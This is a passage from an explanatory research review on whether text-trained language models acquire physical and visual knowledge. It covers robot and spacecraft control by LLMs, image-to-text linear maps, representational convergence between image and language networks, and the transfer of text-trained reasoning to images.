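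Differences in memory are easier to see. In the studies that Hauptman and colleagues review, only half of blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas every sighted participant did. GPT-4 readily gives the colours of aardvarks and axolotls. A model trained on so much text may not need to infer what it can recall. Some smaller models, however, answer that bananas are green, because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. LeCun pointed to this problem, that writers leave out the obvious, and it affected these smaller models but not GPT-4.

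People born blind are an imperfect comparison for text-only models because they have touch, hearing and a body that moves. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) describes an experiment in which people conveyed words by silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people do not handle, but just as often for objects that people handle. Blind people know how to peel a banana from their own physical experience, which text-only models lack. This may be why Xu and colleagues found such low agreement about movements.

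### Knowing a fact and using it

Knowing a physical fact does not guarantee using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that most blind participants in an earlier study could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups.

Language models show a similar pattern with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 words, such as "justice". They classified the answers as bodily experience, emotion, social life or association with other words. For each type, they checked whether models and people produced it for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models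 gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

The same models did much better when the researchers named a quality, such as colour or touch, and asked for a rating. The best came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people's own ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features in two Gemma 3 models that tracked some of these qualities, and steering with those features made the models mention the corresponding experience more often. The models therefore represented at least some of the information but seldom used it unprompted. Tests that ask directly about physical qualities may overstate how much this knowledge affects what a model writes when it isn't asked about them.

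### How a language model moves a body

A text-only model can control a machine if a program connects it to the machine's sensors and motors. The program reads the sensors and writes values such as the angle and speed of each joint and the tilt of the body into the prompt. The prompt also contains an explanation of the numbers and may include earlier readings with the actions that followed them. The model writes its next action as text, for example a list of target angles. The program sends these to the motors, reads the sensors again and builds the next prompt.

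The targets do not move the joints by themselves. A conventional controller calculates the turning force for each joint, commonly as

*τ* = *K*ₚ(*q** − *q*) − *K*𝒹*v*

where *q** is the target angle, *q* the current angle and *v* the joint's speed. The constants *K*ₚ and *K*𝒹 set how hard the controller pulls towards the target and how strongly it resists fast movement. Suppose the model asks for a knee angle of 0.50 radians when the knee is at 0.30 and turning at 0.4 radians a second. With constants of 20 and 0.5, the force is 20 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.8 newton-metres. The controller can repeat this calculation hundreds of times a second, while a large language model may need a second or more for one answer. Much of the skill of staying upright can therefore lie in the controller.

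In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models* (2023), Wang, Zhang, Chen and Sreenath gave GPT-4 a record of recent sensor readings and actions, and it wrote the next joint targets for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot walked without any fine-tuning of the model. The examples in the prompt helped a great deal, because they came from a separate controller that could already make the robot walk. Walking is repetitive, so GPT-4 could have kept the robot going largely by continuing a pattern in the numbers, which requires no knowledge of legs or balance. Shoving the robot in ways that the examples did not cover would help show whether GPT-4 was using such knowledge or mostly continuing the pattern.

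A model can also write code that calculates a whole movement. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (2023), Kwon, Di Palo and Johns asked GPT-4 to produce the path of a real robot arm's gripper as a dense series of positions and orientations. They used the same prompt for 30 everyday tasks, such as wiping a plate with a sponge. The prompt contained no example movements, and GPT-4 had no library of ready-made actions. It succeeded at a range of these tasks and could sometimes detect a failure and plan again.

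This is better evidence of transfer from text than the walking robot, since GPT-4 had no movement to copy. To wipe a plate, it had to connect the word "wipe" with a back-and-forth path at the height of the plate's surface. Separate vision models located the objects and supplied their positions as numbers, and the arm's own controller moved the joints. GPT-4 contributed mostly geometry, written as code. That may explain how it could plan a wiping motion when models of the same period were poor at rating how much an action involves the torso.

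*Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (2024) describes how Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues entered a language model in a competition to manoeuvre satellites in the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program. The model received the spacecraft's state as text, replied with thruster commands, and came second. The researchers had used careful prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning, so the ranking does not show what the model could have done with its original training alone. A simulated spacecraft also suits a text interface well, because a few numbers describe its motion almost completely and there is no contact with the ground to account for.

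Household robots have to deal with more things that are hard to express in numbers. For *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had leading language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through parts of a delivery task, such as finding a package of butter and bringing it to someone. The models chose where to go and what to do, and conventional software drove the wheels. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people directing the same robot averaged 95 per cent. Models did worst at planning multi-step movements and at noticing what the people around them needed. Versions fine-tuned for reasoning about the physical world scored no better.

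The result shows that a robot can fail for reasons other than poor motor control, since the models did not have to control wheels or joints. It does not measure learning from text alone, because these models could also take in images. The tests date from October 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

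## Connecting images to a network trained on text

In the experiments so far, text-only models received everything as text, even a robot's joint angles. An image encoder can instead convert a photograph into vectors that are fed to the model, a kind of input it was not trained on. If the model can use these vectors after very little adjustment, what it learned about cats from text probably has something in common with what the encoder learned about cats from pictures.

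### A single linear map

A language model begins by replacing each token with a vector. In GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers. An image encoder typically divides a picture into small squares and produces a vector for each, with perhaps 1,024 numbers. GPT-J cannot use these vectors directly, because they have the wrong length and their numbers stand for different things. The simplest converter is a linear map:

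*e* = *Wx* + *b*

Here *x* is the encoder's vector, *e* is the vector that GPT-J receives, *W* is a grid of 4,096 by 1,024 numbers, and *b* is a list of 4,096 numbers.

To train the map, researchers give GPT-J the converted vectors of a photograph, followed by its caption. They calculate the usual penalty for each caption token and adjust *W* and *b* to reduce it. Both networks stay frozen, meaning their own parameters do not change. The map has about 4.2 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-J.

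In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) trained maps of this kind. GPT-J could then caption photographs and answer questions about them about as well as systems whose developers had also adjusted the networks themselves. This is informative because a linear map can only rotate, stretch and mix the encoder's numbers. It treats every vector in the same way, so it cannot identify an object and then look up the right word. If both networks place cats near dogs and far from buses, a single map can take all three from the encoder's space to GPT-J's.

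But a linear map of this size can send up to 1,024 independent directions anywhere, so it could in principle connect about a thousand concepts one by one, even if the two networks arranged them quite differently. Correct captions for objects absent from the map's training data would be stronger evidence that the arrangements are similar.

The trained map does only part of the work of turning images into text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann et al., 2023) found that the vectors it produced did not yet correspond to words for what was in the image. Neurons deeper inside GPT-J turned them into text about the image. Those neurons had formed during training on text alone, so at least some of what a network learns from text can be used to process photographs once a trained map connects the network to images.

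### What the image encoder had already learned

The encoder may have learned from language too, in which case its vectors are not a purely visual input. Merullo and colleagues therefore compared three encoders. CLIP had learned to match photographs with captions, and NF-ResNet had learned to sort photographs into named categories. BEIT had learned without any words, by filling in hidden parts of images.

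GPT-J did best with CLIP and worst with BEIT. On some tests, it answered worse with BEIT's vectors than with no image at all. All three encoders were equally good at conveying general properties, such as whether an animal was large or small. BEIT was worse at conveying which animal it was, such as a hippo or an elephant.

CLIP's success is weak evidence that training on text and training on images produce similar representations, because CLIP's image representations were already shaped by captions. The BEIT result is a fairer test, and it supports only a rough similarity. It may also understate the similarity, because an encoder trained without captions or labels may not represent categories in a form that a linear map can easily use.

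### Which text prepares a model for images

Merullo and colleagues used a finished language model, so they could not tell which parts of its training text had helped. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained their own language models on text they had selected. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. The researchers then connected each model to a frozen image encoder, usually a version of CLIP. They trained the connection on 1 million captioned images and fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of which included images. The images were the same for every model in a comparison, so differences in the final scores came from the text.

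The tests consisted of 16 benchmarks in four groups. General questions about what is in a picture and questions that required reading text and charts mainly measured perception. Science and mathematics questions with diagrams, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects or judging depth, relied more on reasoning.

Han and colleagues first trained 16 models, each on one kind of text. The best models on the vision-centric tasks, all scoring above 42 per cent, had trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text about art or food. Training on ordinary web pages gave the best results on the two perception groups and on a separate test of whether an object was present in a picture, especially when the object was small. Han and colleagues suggest this is because web text mentions many different things, including minor details of a scene.

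They then varied the amount of each kind of text. Raising the share of reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) improved visual scores until it reached 75 per cent. Text that described how things look was necessary, but a little was enough. The best of 30 mixtures had 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description, and averaged 32.7 per cent on the benchmarks. The exact proportions are uncertain, because a mixture with 70 per cent reasoning text scored 32.6, the worst mixture scored 30.7, and the researchers used a single random seed. A model that will later receive images seems to benefit more from additional code and mathematics than from additional visual description, and this surprising result is more reliable than the exact proportions.

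Han and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. The first used the mixture that had worked best for language tasks, with about 33 per cent reasoning text and 22 per cent visual description. The second used a balanced mixture, with about 52 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description. The table gives their scores after training on images.

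| Group of benchmarks | Language mixture | Balanced mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General perception | 46.92 | 49.59 | +2.67 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | +2.14 |
| Science and mathematics | 28.35 | 29.02 | +0.67 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | +0.28 |

The balanced mixture did better in every group, with the largest gains in perception. This fits poorly with Han and colleagues' view that reasoning text mainly builds visual reasoning, while perception comes from varied text and later training on images. The balanced mixture also contained much less literature and more encyclopedia articles, and it produced a slightly better language model overall.

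Other evidence supports their view more strongly. They repeated the experiment with DINOv2 and MAE, two encoders trained only on images. Scores on the reasoning groups rose similarly with the share of reasoning text for all three encoders, so this benefit did not depend on the encoder having learned from captions. Perception scores followed no common pattern. The maze results in an earlier section also support this view, since training only the image-processing part of a Qwen model greatly improved its routes through pictured mazes.

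Han and colleagues also removed different kinds of examples from the later training on images. Perception scores fell most when they removed perception examples. Removing reasoning examples had little effect on perception scores and a modest effect on reasoning scores. But the training data included 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so some of the difference may reflect how much data they removed.

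A more serious problem is that a model can answer some questions about a picture without seeing it. Han and colleagues added a stage in which the models trained on the questions and answers without the images. This "blind" training raised the balanced model's score on science and mathematics from 29.02 to 31.25 per cent, but lowered its score on reading text and charts. Training on text about science may improve guesses in the same way. Testing every model with and without the pictures would show how much of the benefit from training on reasoning text depends on seeing the image.

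The models' explanations are another reason for caution, because training on code made them much longer but not much more often sound. As the share of code in the training text rose from zero to 100 per cent, the average explanation of a visual answer grew from about 8 words to 53. The share of explanations that an automated judge found logically sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent.

### Learning from text and images together

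A later study from Meta, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), examined whether training on images also helps with text. The researchers trained each network from scratch on up to three tasks: predicting text, describing images and generating images. They kept image training fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Every measure of visual understanding and generation improved, including the prediction of images that had no description.

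Adding captioned images helped the network generate images but slightly lowered its scores on language tasks. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the unusual style of captions. Training on image generation had little effect on either language or visual understanding.

Knowledge of the world gained from text cannot be the whole reason that training on text helps a network with images. In another experiment, researchers replaced the web text with strings in which every "word" was one letter repeated a few times. These strings contain no information about the world, yet they reduced the network's error in predicting photographs by more than real web text did. Training on plain coloured backgrounds also made the network better at predicting text, whereas training on real photographs made it worse.

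Text may therefore help partly because it is easy practice for the parts of the network that both tasks use. The experiment with repeated letters measured only prediction error, so knowledge from text could still explain the better answers to questions about images.

The study also tested single concepts with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed a concept such as "yellow" from the image-generation data but kept it in the captions and questions. The network learned to recognize yellow objects but could not draw them. Some knowledge of size, number and spatial relations did carry over from recognition to drawing. Almost nothing carried over from drawing to recognition at first, except a little knowledge of number. But when the researchers later added the missing examples, a network that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to recognize it faster than one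 that had never encountered it. Testing a network without further training can therefore miss some of what it has learned.

The order of training matters too. When the researchers began with text alone and added images later, visual scores fell steadily as the text stage grew longer. This comparison is not entirely fair, because total training was fixed and a longer text stage left less training on images. In a second experiment, the networks had text stages of different lengths, followed by the same training on text and images. Those with a longer text stage directed less of their attention to the image, which the researchers call "vision laziness". A model that has learned a lot from text may be able to answer many questions about pictures without relying much on them.

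### Whether separately trained networks converge

The success of simple maps between networks suggests that different networks represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a common model of the world, whatever modality they learn from. The name likens text and images to two kinds of shadow in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

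Researchers cannot test this by comparing vectors number by number, because each network has its own coordinates. Instead, they can compare which things each network treats as similar. Take a photograph of a tabby cat and its caption. Suppose the three photographs closest to it in an image network are of another cat, a lynx and a sofa, while the three closest captions in a language model belong to the other cat, the lynx and a veterinary clinic. Two of the three neighbours match, so the score for this item is 0.67. In general, with *k* neighbours, the score is

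*s* = |*N*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ ∩ *N*ₜₑₓₜ| / *k*

where the two *N*s are the sets of neighbours in the image network and the language model. The average over all items is the networks' agreement. In a survey of such measures, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, note that this one is useful for studying local structure, meaning which things lie close together.

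Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared ten neighbours for each. They found that more capable language models agreed more with image networks, though the agreement was far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with one pair of networks and got a score of 0.135, which means that between one and two neighbours out of ten matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01.

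Koepke and colleagues also made the strongest criticism of this evidence. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles, so two networks can agree because the collection contains no closer matches. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbours can be cars photographed from the same angle in the image network and captions about the same make of car in the language model, so the two sets no longer match even though both are reasonable.

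When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, agreement between the image network and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two networks of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall. Agreement between the image network and the language model also stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The two networks therefore sort things into similar broad categories, such as vehicles, but arrange the things within a category much less similarly. Koepke and colleagues also found that the increase in agreement with more capable language models levelled off in recent ones.

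*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) replies that poor captions explain this last result. For 21 language models, it measured the correlation between agreement with an image network and scores on a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and 0.59 when a model had shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical word problems, so it seems to reflect knowledge of the world more than general capability.

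With good captions, the best agreement between separately trained image and language networks was just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same modality. These tests again used 1,024 pictures. The results give new support to the claim that more capable language models agree more with image networks, but they do not rule out the criticism that this agreement is coarse. The separately trained networks also scored higher than CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained specifically to match pictures with captions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two networks can connect images with their descriptions well.

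Researchers disagree about whether larger models will close the gap between image and text representations. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue that no linear map can fully align the two, because differences in the data will remain at any scale. They also found that vision-language models failed less often when their parts were better aligned. Their argument is compatible with the success of Merullo and colleagues' maps, which needed to carry over only enough information for a caption.

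*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation. Both modalities must show the same world, and the training must relate the same states of that world in each. The paper suggests that these conditions explain why language models, which learn by predicting the next token, align only partly with vision models. The paper's own text network, trained by a different method, aligned better than language models 660 times larger. The degree of convergence may therefore depend more on the training objective than on network size.

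### Written words in networks trained only on images

A network trained only on images is the opposite case from a text-only model. Its training pictures include signs, labels and book covers, so it could in principle learn that the written word "horse" goes with pictures of horses. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva tested this in *Reading Between the Layers* (October 2026). They trained a simple classifier to name objects from a network's activity on photographs, then applied it to images they had made of written words in many fonts. They also trained a classifier on the word images and applied it to the photographs.

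Two networks with about 1 billion parameters, trained only on images by the DINO and MAE methods, transferred almost nothing between photographs and written words in either direction. Both could recognize objects in photographs and tell written words apart, but they represented the two separately, with no sign of a link between a written word and the thing it names. A CLIP network of similar size, trained with captions, did transfer, but only in its deepest layers. Those layers also matched a photograph of a horse more closely with the word "horse" than with "house".

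Merullo and colleagues used captions to train a map between the two networks. Karki and colleagues' test was harder because nothing outside the network connected the word to the object. Two networks may therefore arrange concepts in similar ways and still need examples that show which vector corresponds to which word.

However, a DINO network with 7 billion parameters, trained on more images, did show measurable transfer. Greater size, more data or both can partly make up for the lack of captions, which gives the convergence hypothesis some support. Text-only models have an easier task than image-only models in one respect, because people write about what things look like much more often than photographs show a word next to the thing it names.

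### Pretraining on video instead of text

If text taught a network everything it needs for visual tasks, pretraining on video should give no advantage on those tasks. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Hassan and colleagues, October 2025) compared CogVideoX1.5, a 5-billion-parameter video generator, with Qwen3-4B, a language model of similar size. The researchers froze both networks and trained small sets of added parameters on the same puzzles. The language model received each puzzle as a text grid and wrote out the solution. The video network received a picture of the puzzle and generated a short video ending with the solution.

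The video network solved 16.75 per cent of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples, and the language model solved 8.00 per cent. The video network also learned most of the other tasks from fewer examples. One of these was to connect two points on a grid by the shortest route, and the table shows how often each network drew an unbroken path.

| Training examples | Video network | Language model |
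|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.0% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 94.0% | 53.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 71.0% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 87.0% |

The video network also did better on mazes, and more of what it learned on small mazes transferred to larger ones. The two networks were about equal on patterns that develop along a single line of cells, but the video network did better on two-dimensional patterns, where a language model has to find vertical neighbours in a long string.

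Acuaviva and colleagues attribute the advantage to pretraining on video, but the two networks also received the puzzles in different forms. A picture keeps neighboring cells next to each other, and the video network's design may suit grids regardless of its training. Training the same two designs from random starting values would separate the effects of pretraining and design. The language model also had to write its answer without reasoning first, which had seriously handicapped AlphaMaze. The video network's training also included some language, because its developers had trained it to generate videos from written descriptions.

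The comparison therefore shows only that a small language model learns grid puzzles slowly when it must answer immediately, not that video is better in general. In chess, unlike the other games, the language model was better at finding a move that gives checkmate, probably because people have written down so many chess games and so much advice about them.

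## Training reasoning on text and testing it on images

Han and colleagues varied the text that a model learned from before it received any images. Developers can also add text-only training at the end, to a vision-language model that can already read images. This later training mostly rewards a way of working, such as writing out a long solution and checking it, and only on written problems. If the model then works the same way on a chart or a photograph, the habit has carried over from text to images. Because these models have already been trained on images, success requires less generalization than it did for the text-only GPT-J.

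The usual method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training makes each solution more or less likely according to its advantage,

*A* = *r* − *μ*

where *r* is the solution's reward and *μ* is the average reward of the group. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The French company Mistral gives 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a right answer, with small adjustments for length and language. If two out of eight well-formatted solutions are right, the average is 0.325, so the right ones have an advantage of 0.675 and the wrong ones −0.225. The reward for a right answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it. Long, self-checking solutions become more common if they are right more often. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, is imitation of solutions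 already written, often by a stronger model.

### Higher scores on pictures after training on text

*Magistral* (2025) reports that Mistral applied this method to Mistral Medium 3, which accepts images, using about 38,000 mathematical problems and 35,000 programming problems. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.8 to 73.6 per cent. Most of its scores on image tests held steady or rose, although the training problems contained no images. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, its score rose by 5 points to 70 per cent. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version, it rose by 4.4 points in the standard form and by 12 points, to 52.1 per cent, in the form that puts the question inside the picture.

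The model also reasoned at length about all types of image question, although it had been rewarded for this only on text. But the largest improvements were on science questions that require reasoning in words, so part of the improvement may come from better use of the text around a picture.

*X-Reasoner* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model. Imitation used 114,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming, with long solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, and reinforcement learning used 57,000 mathematical questions. The table gives the results, as percentages, on MMMU-Pro and on a set of questions about medical images.

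| Text-only training | MMMU-Pro | Medical images | Average answer (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 41.8 | 122 |
| Imitation | 40.4 | 45.0 | 946 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 44.4 | 232 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 42.5 | 45.7 | 977 |

Both methods carried over to images, and they worked best together. On three of four benchmarks, the final model beat models of similar size that had been trained on reasoning about images, and it came within 0.3 points of the best on the fourth.

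The subject of the training mattered too. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on mathematical problems with pictures by 3.4 points and roughly doubled the length of the answers. Training on medical questions raised that score by only 1.5 points and left the length unchanged. This is consistent with the model having learned a habit of longer reasoning, though practice in mathematics should help with such problems anyway.

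### Whether better text knowledge explains the gains

Training on text could raise image scores simply by improving a model's guesses, as Han and colleagues' "blind" training seems to have done. To test this, Liu and colleagues hid the pictures, gave each question to the original and trained models three times, and removed the questions that either model answered correctly all three times. The trained model still led on the remaining questions, but its lead shrank from 4.3 to 3.0 points on MMMU-Pro and from 6.2 to 2.7 on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures. Better guessing may still explain some of this lead, because questions that a model guessed correctly only once or twice stayed in the test.

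Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, took models that accept video and sound and trained them on written scripts. The scripts described what a viewer would see and hear, and were followed by multiple-choice questions. A question might require the model to keep track of a person across several scenes. The networks that process images and sound stayed frozen. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on these scripts, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, the average of its nine scores for reasoning about video and sound rose from 39.8 to 49.4. Training on actual video and sound, with the same questions in the reinforcement learning stage, raised the average to 47.4 and took more than twice as much computing time.

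The scripts described real videos, so they might have taught the model what tends to happen in videos. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the training with scripts about fictional events, all written by a text-only model, and the average still rose to 47.5. Invented events cannot supply facts about the test videos, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

In a separate test, nine models answered questions that required combining facts about videos in two or three steps. Every model had already answered simple questions about those facts correctly, but together they answered only 64.1 per cent of the two-step questions and 62.3 per cent of the three-step ones correctly. The models often failed to combine facts they already had, a weakness that practice on text could plausibly correct.

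The model improved less evenly than the average suggests. Two of the nine scores account for half of the total gain. For one of these, another language model judges the quality of what the model would say next in a conversation, so better writing could raise the score even if the model used the video no better. The average score on simpler perception tests fell slightly after the text training, from 77.4 to 76.4, whereas training on video and sound raised it to 79.1.

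Training on text helps least when the hard part of a task is perceiving the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) tested this with a task designed so that the answer depended on the picture, and accuracy fell to zero when grey rectangles replaced the test images. Reinforcement learning with real images improved performance on this task. Reinforcement learning without visual information produced almost none of that improvement, even though the model was tested on real images. It did raise scores on benchmarks that allow shortcuts, so a higher score on an image benchmark is weak evidence that a model has become better at perceiving images.

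### The same task in words and in pictures

Benchmarks mix many skills, so a cleaner test gives a model the same problem as text and as an image. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with two tasks, adding up the areas of several shapes and naming the grid position of the shape closest to a given one. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 4,000 written examples of each task, then tested them on written problems and on pictures.

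After imitation, the larger model answered 99.8 per cent of the written grid problems correctly but only 4.2 per cent of the pictured ones. The smaller model scored 99.2 and 4.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised the scores on pictured grids slightly, to 5.2 per cent for the larger model and 6.2 for the smaller. On pictured areas, the larger model scored 16.2 per cent after imitation and 28.0 after reinforcement learning.

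Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that skill at reasoning over text does not automatically extend to images. But the scores on pictured grids are too low for reasoning to be the main problem. Each picture contained at most six shapes, so a model that read every position correctly and then picked one of the other shapes at random would be right at least 20 per cent of the time. The written version stated the row and column numbers, but the models evidently could not work them out from the pictures, and practice at comparing distances would not fix that.

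A later stage of the experiment supports this explanation. The smaller model reached 49.6 per cent when it was trained on pictured grids by reinforcement learning, and 64.4 per cent when it had practised on the written version first. The text training had taught the model something useful for pictures, but the benefit appeared only after the model had also practised on pictures. Text practice did not help when the model was then trained to imitate example solutions for pictures, probably because those solutions already spelled out the method.

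### Reading a problem without reasoning well about it

A vision-language model can reason worse from an image than from text even when it can read the image. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) turned written mathematical problems into pictures of the same text, which vision-language models can read almost perfectly. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 50.9 per cent of the problems from text and 39.9 per cent from pictures. It solved 52.9 per cent when it first copied out the text from the picture and then worked from its copy.

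The gap is smaller in stronger models but has not disappeared. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0 per cent from text and 77.8 per cent from pictures of the text. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 76.1 and 66.0 per cent.

The researchers then selected problems that a model had solved from text but not from the picture, and used them for reinforcement learning, either as text or as pictures. The table gives each model's average score on six image benchmarks.

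| Model (billions of parameters) | Before | Trained on text | Trained on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (1) | 27.7 | 29.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3) | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7) | 44.3 | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 60.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 |

Training on text produced a little under half of the gain from training on pictures. Two of the six benchmarks were pictures of text, which favoured the models trained on such pictures, but the ratio is about the same on the other four (an average gain of 1.8 points from text and 3.8 from pictures). The comparison probably understates what text training can do, because the researchers chose problems that the model could already solve from text, so it had less to learn from the text versions.

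Lau and colleagues also showed the models each problem's picture and trained them to imitate the correct solutions they had written from text. For three of the four models, this raised the average score less than reinforcement learning on text alone did. For the newest model, imitation lowered the score on a benchmark of science and coding questions from 30.6 to 24.1 per cent. Training on pictures therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer to picture tests than training on text with a different method.

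A model can also acquire some of the habit without further training. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) calculated how reinforcement learning had changed a language model's parameters and added these changes to the language part of a vision-language model. Adding only the strongest directions of change worked better than adding all of them in 12 of 15 comparisons. Some of the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a language model can therefore improve reasoning about images, while others are less useful outside the original model.

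### A shortcut learned from text

Two models can learn different rules and still score equally well in training. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, found a case in which training on images replaced a poor rule learned from text. They trained a small network from scratch on problems like this one: there is a red circle and a green triangle; the circle goes with item A and the triangle with item B; which item goes with red? The network has to link "red" to "circle" and then "circle" to item A.

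The network could find the circle in two ways. It could use a positional rule, locating red in the first pair and fetching the shape from that position. Or it could use what the researchers call a symbolic rule, looking for the shape associated with red wherever the pair is. Both rules work perfectly on short lists, but the positional rule is likely to fail on longer ones because the network has never had to fetch a shape from, say, the twentieth pair.

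The network trained on written lists of up to eight objects and learned to answer those problems perfectly, but it averaged only 37.2 per cent on longer lists of up to 32 objects. The researchers then trained it on the same task with pictures of the coloured shapes instead of written descriptions, and finally on a mixture of 80 per cent text and 20 per cent pictures. Its average on the longer written lists rose to 69.5 per cent, although the training examples still never contained more than eight objects.

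To find out which rule a network used, Buzeta and colleagues used pairs of problems for which the two rules give different answers. For example, a second problem might list the green triangle first and the red circle second. They copy the network's internal activity from this problem into its processing of the original one. If the activity encodes "second pair", the network will answer with the triangle, but if it encodes "the shape that goes with red", the network will still answer with the circle. In its last layer, the text-trained network relied almost entirely on position, while the network that had also trained on pictures mainly used the symbolic rule. It kept using that rule after text was added back to its training.

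Alternatively, the pictures may have helped only by making the inputs longer, since an image encoder can turn one picture into 196 vectors. The researchers tested this by inserting meaningless tokens between the pairs in the written lists. That raised the text-trained network's average to 57.5 per cent, so longer inputs explain only part of the improvement. Combining picture training with the meaningless tokens raised the average to 83.6 per cent.

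Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures discourage the positional rule because a red circle can be anywhere in an image, so its place carries no information. This is plausible but unconfirmed. A direct test would put each shape in a fixed place in the pictures and check whether the network went back to the positional rule.

The evidence from full-sized models is mixed. On a similar task with long lists of people, cities and foods, Qwen3's vision-language version scored 63.5 per cent, against 48.2 per cent for its text-only version, and also relied more on the symbolic rule. The two versions of the older Qwen2 scored almost the same. Developers also make changes besides adding images when they produce a vision-language version, so the small network provides stronger evidence.

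### Method, perception and the learned rule

The difference between imitation and reinforcement learning cannot by itself explain which habits transfer from text to images, because imitation transferred in *X-Reasoner* but failed on the pictured grids. Part of the explanation is perception, since the grids required exact positions that the models could not extract. The training examples also differed. R1's 114,000 solutions covered many kinds of problem and shared little except general habits, such as checking a step. The grid and area examples each followed one fixed routine, which a model can imitate without learning anything more general. Results from Cheng and colleagues also suggest that variety matters. Imitating solutions to varied reasoning problems raised their model's average by 3.1 points, while imitating solutions to the script questions raised it by only 0.1.

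The training method probably matters mainly because it affects which rule a model learns. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own approach, and an approach that works on many problems is more likely to be general. But the shortcut experiment shows that changing the data can also change which rule the model learns. The model's perception limits where it can use the rule, and even when it reads an image correctly, it may fail to apply a rule that it uses well on text.

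Researchers may be able to tell that a model has learned a narrow rule before testing it on images. Li, Zhang and colleagues also gave their text-trained models written problems that combined the two tasks, such as finding the nearest shape and adding its area to that of the given shape. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 49.4 per cent of these problems and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 46.4 per cent. After imitation training they solved 0.6 and 2.2 per cent, despite excellent scores on the separate tasks. After reinforcement learning they solved 93.0 and 81.2 per cent. Because the problems were in text, errors in visual perception cannot explain the low scores after imitation training.

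## Moral choices in text and in images

Unlike the problems in the last section, moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, but researchers can still check whether a model chooses consistently. If a model's choices favour saving more lives when it reads about an accident, they should do the same when a picture shows that accident.

### One dilemma in three forms

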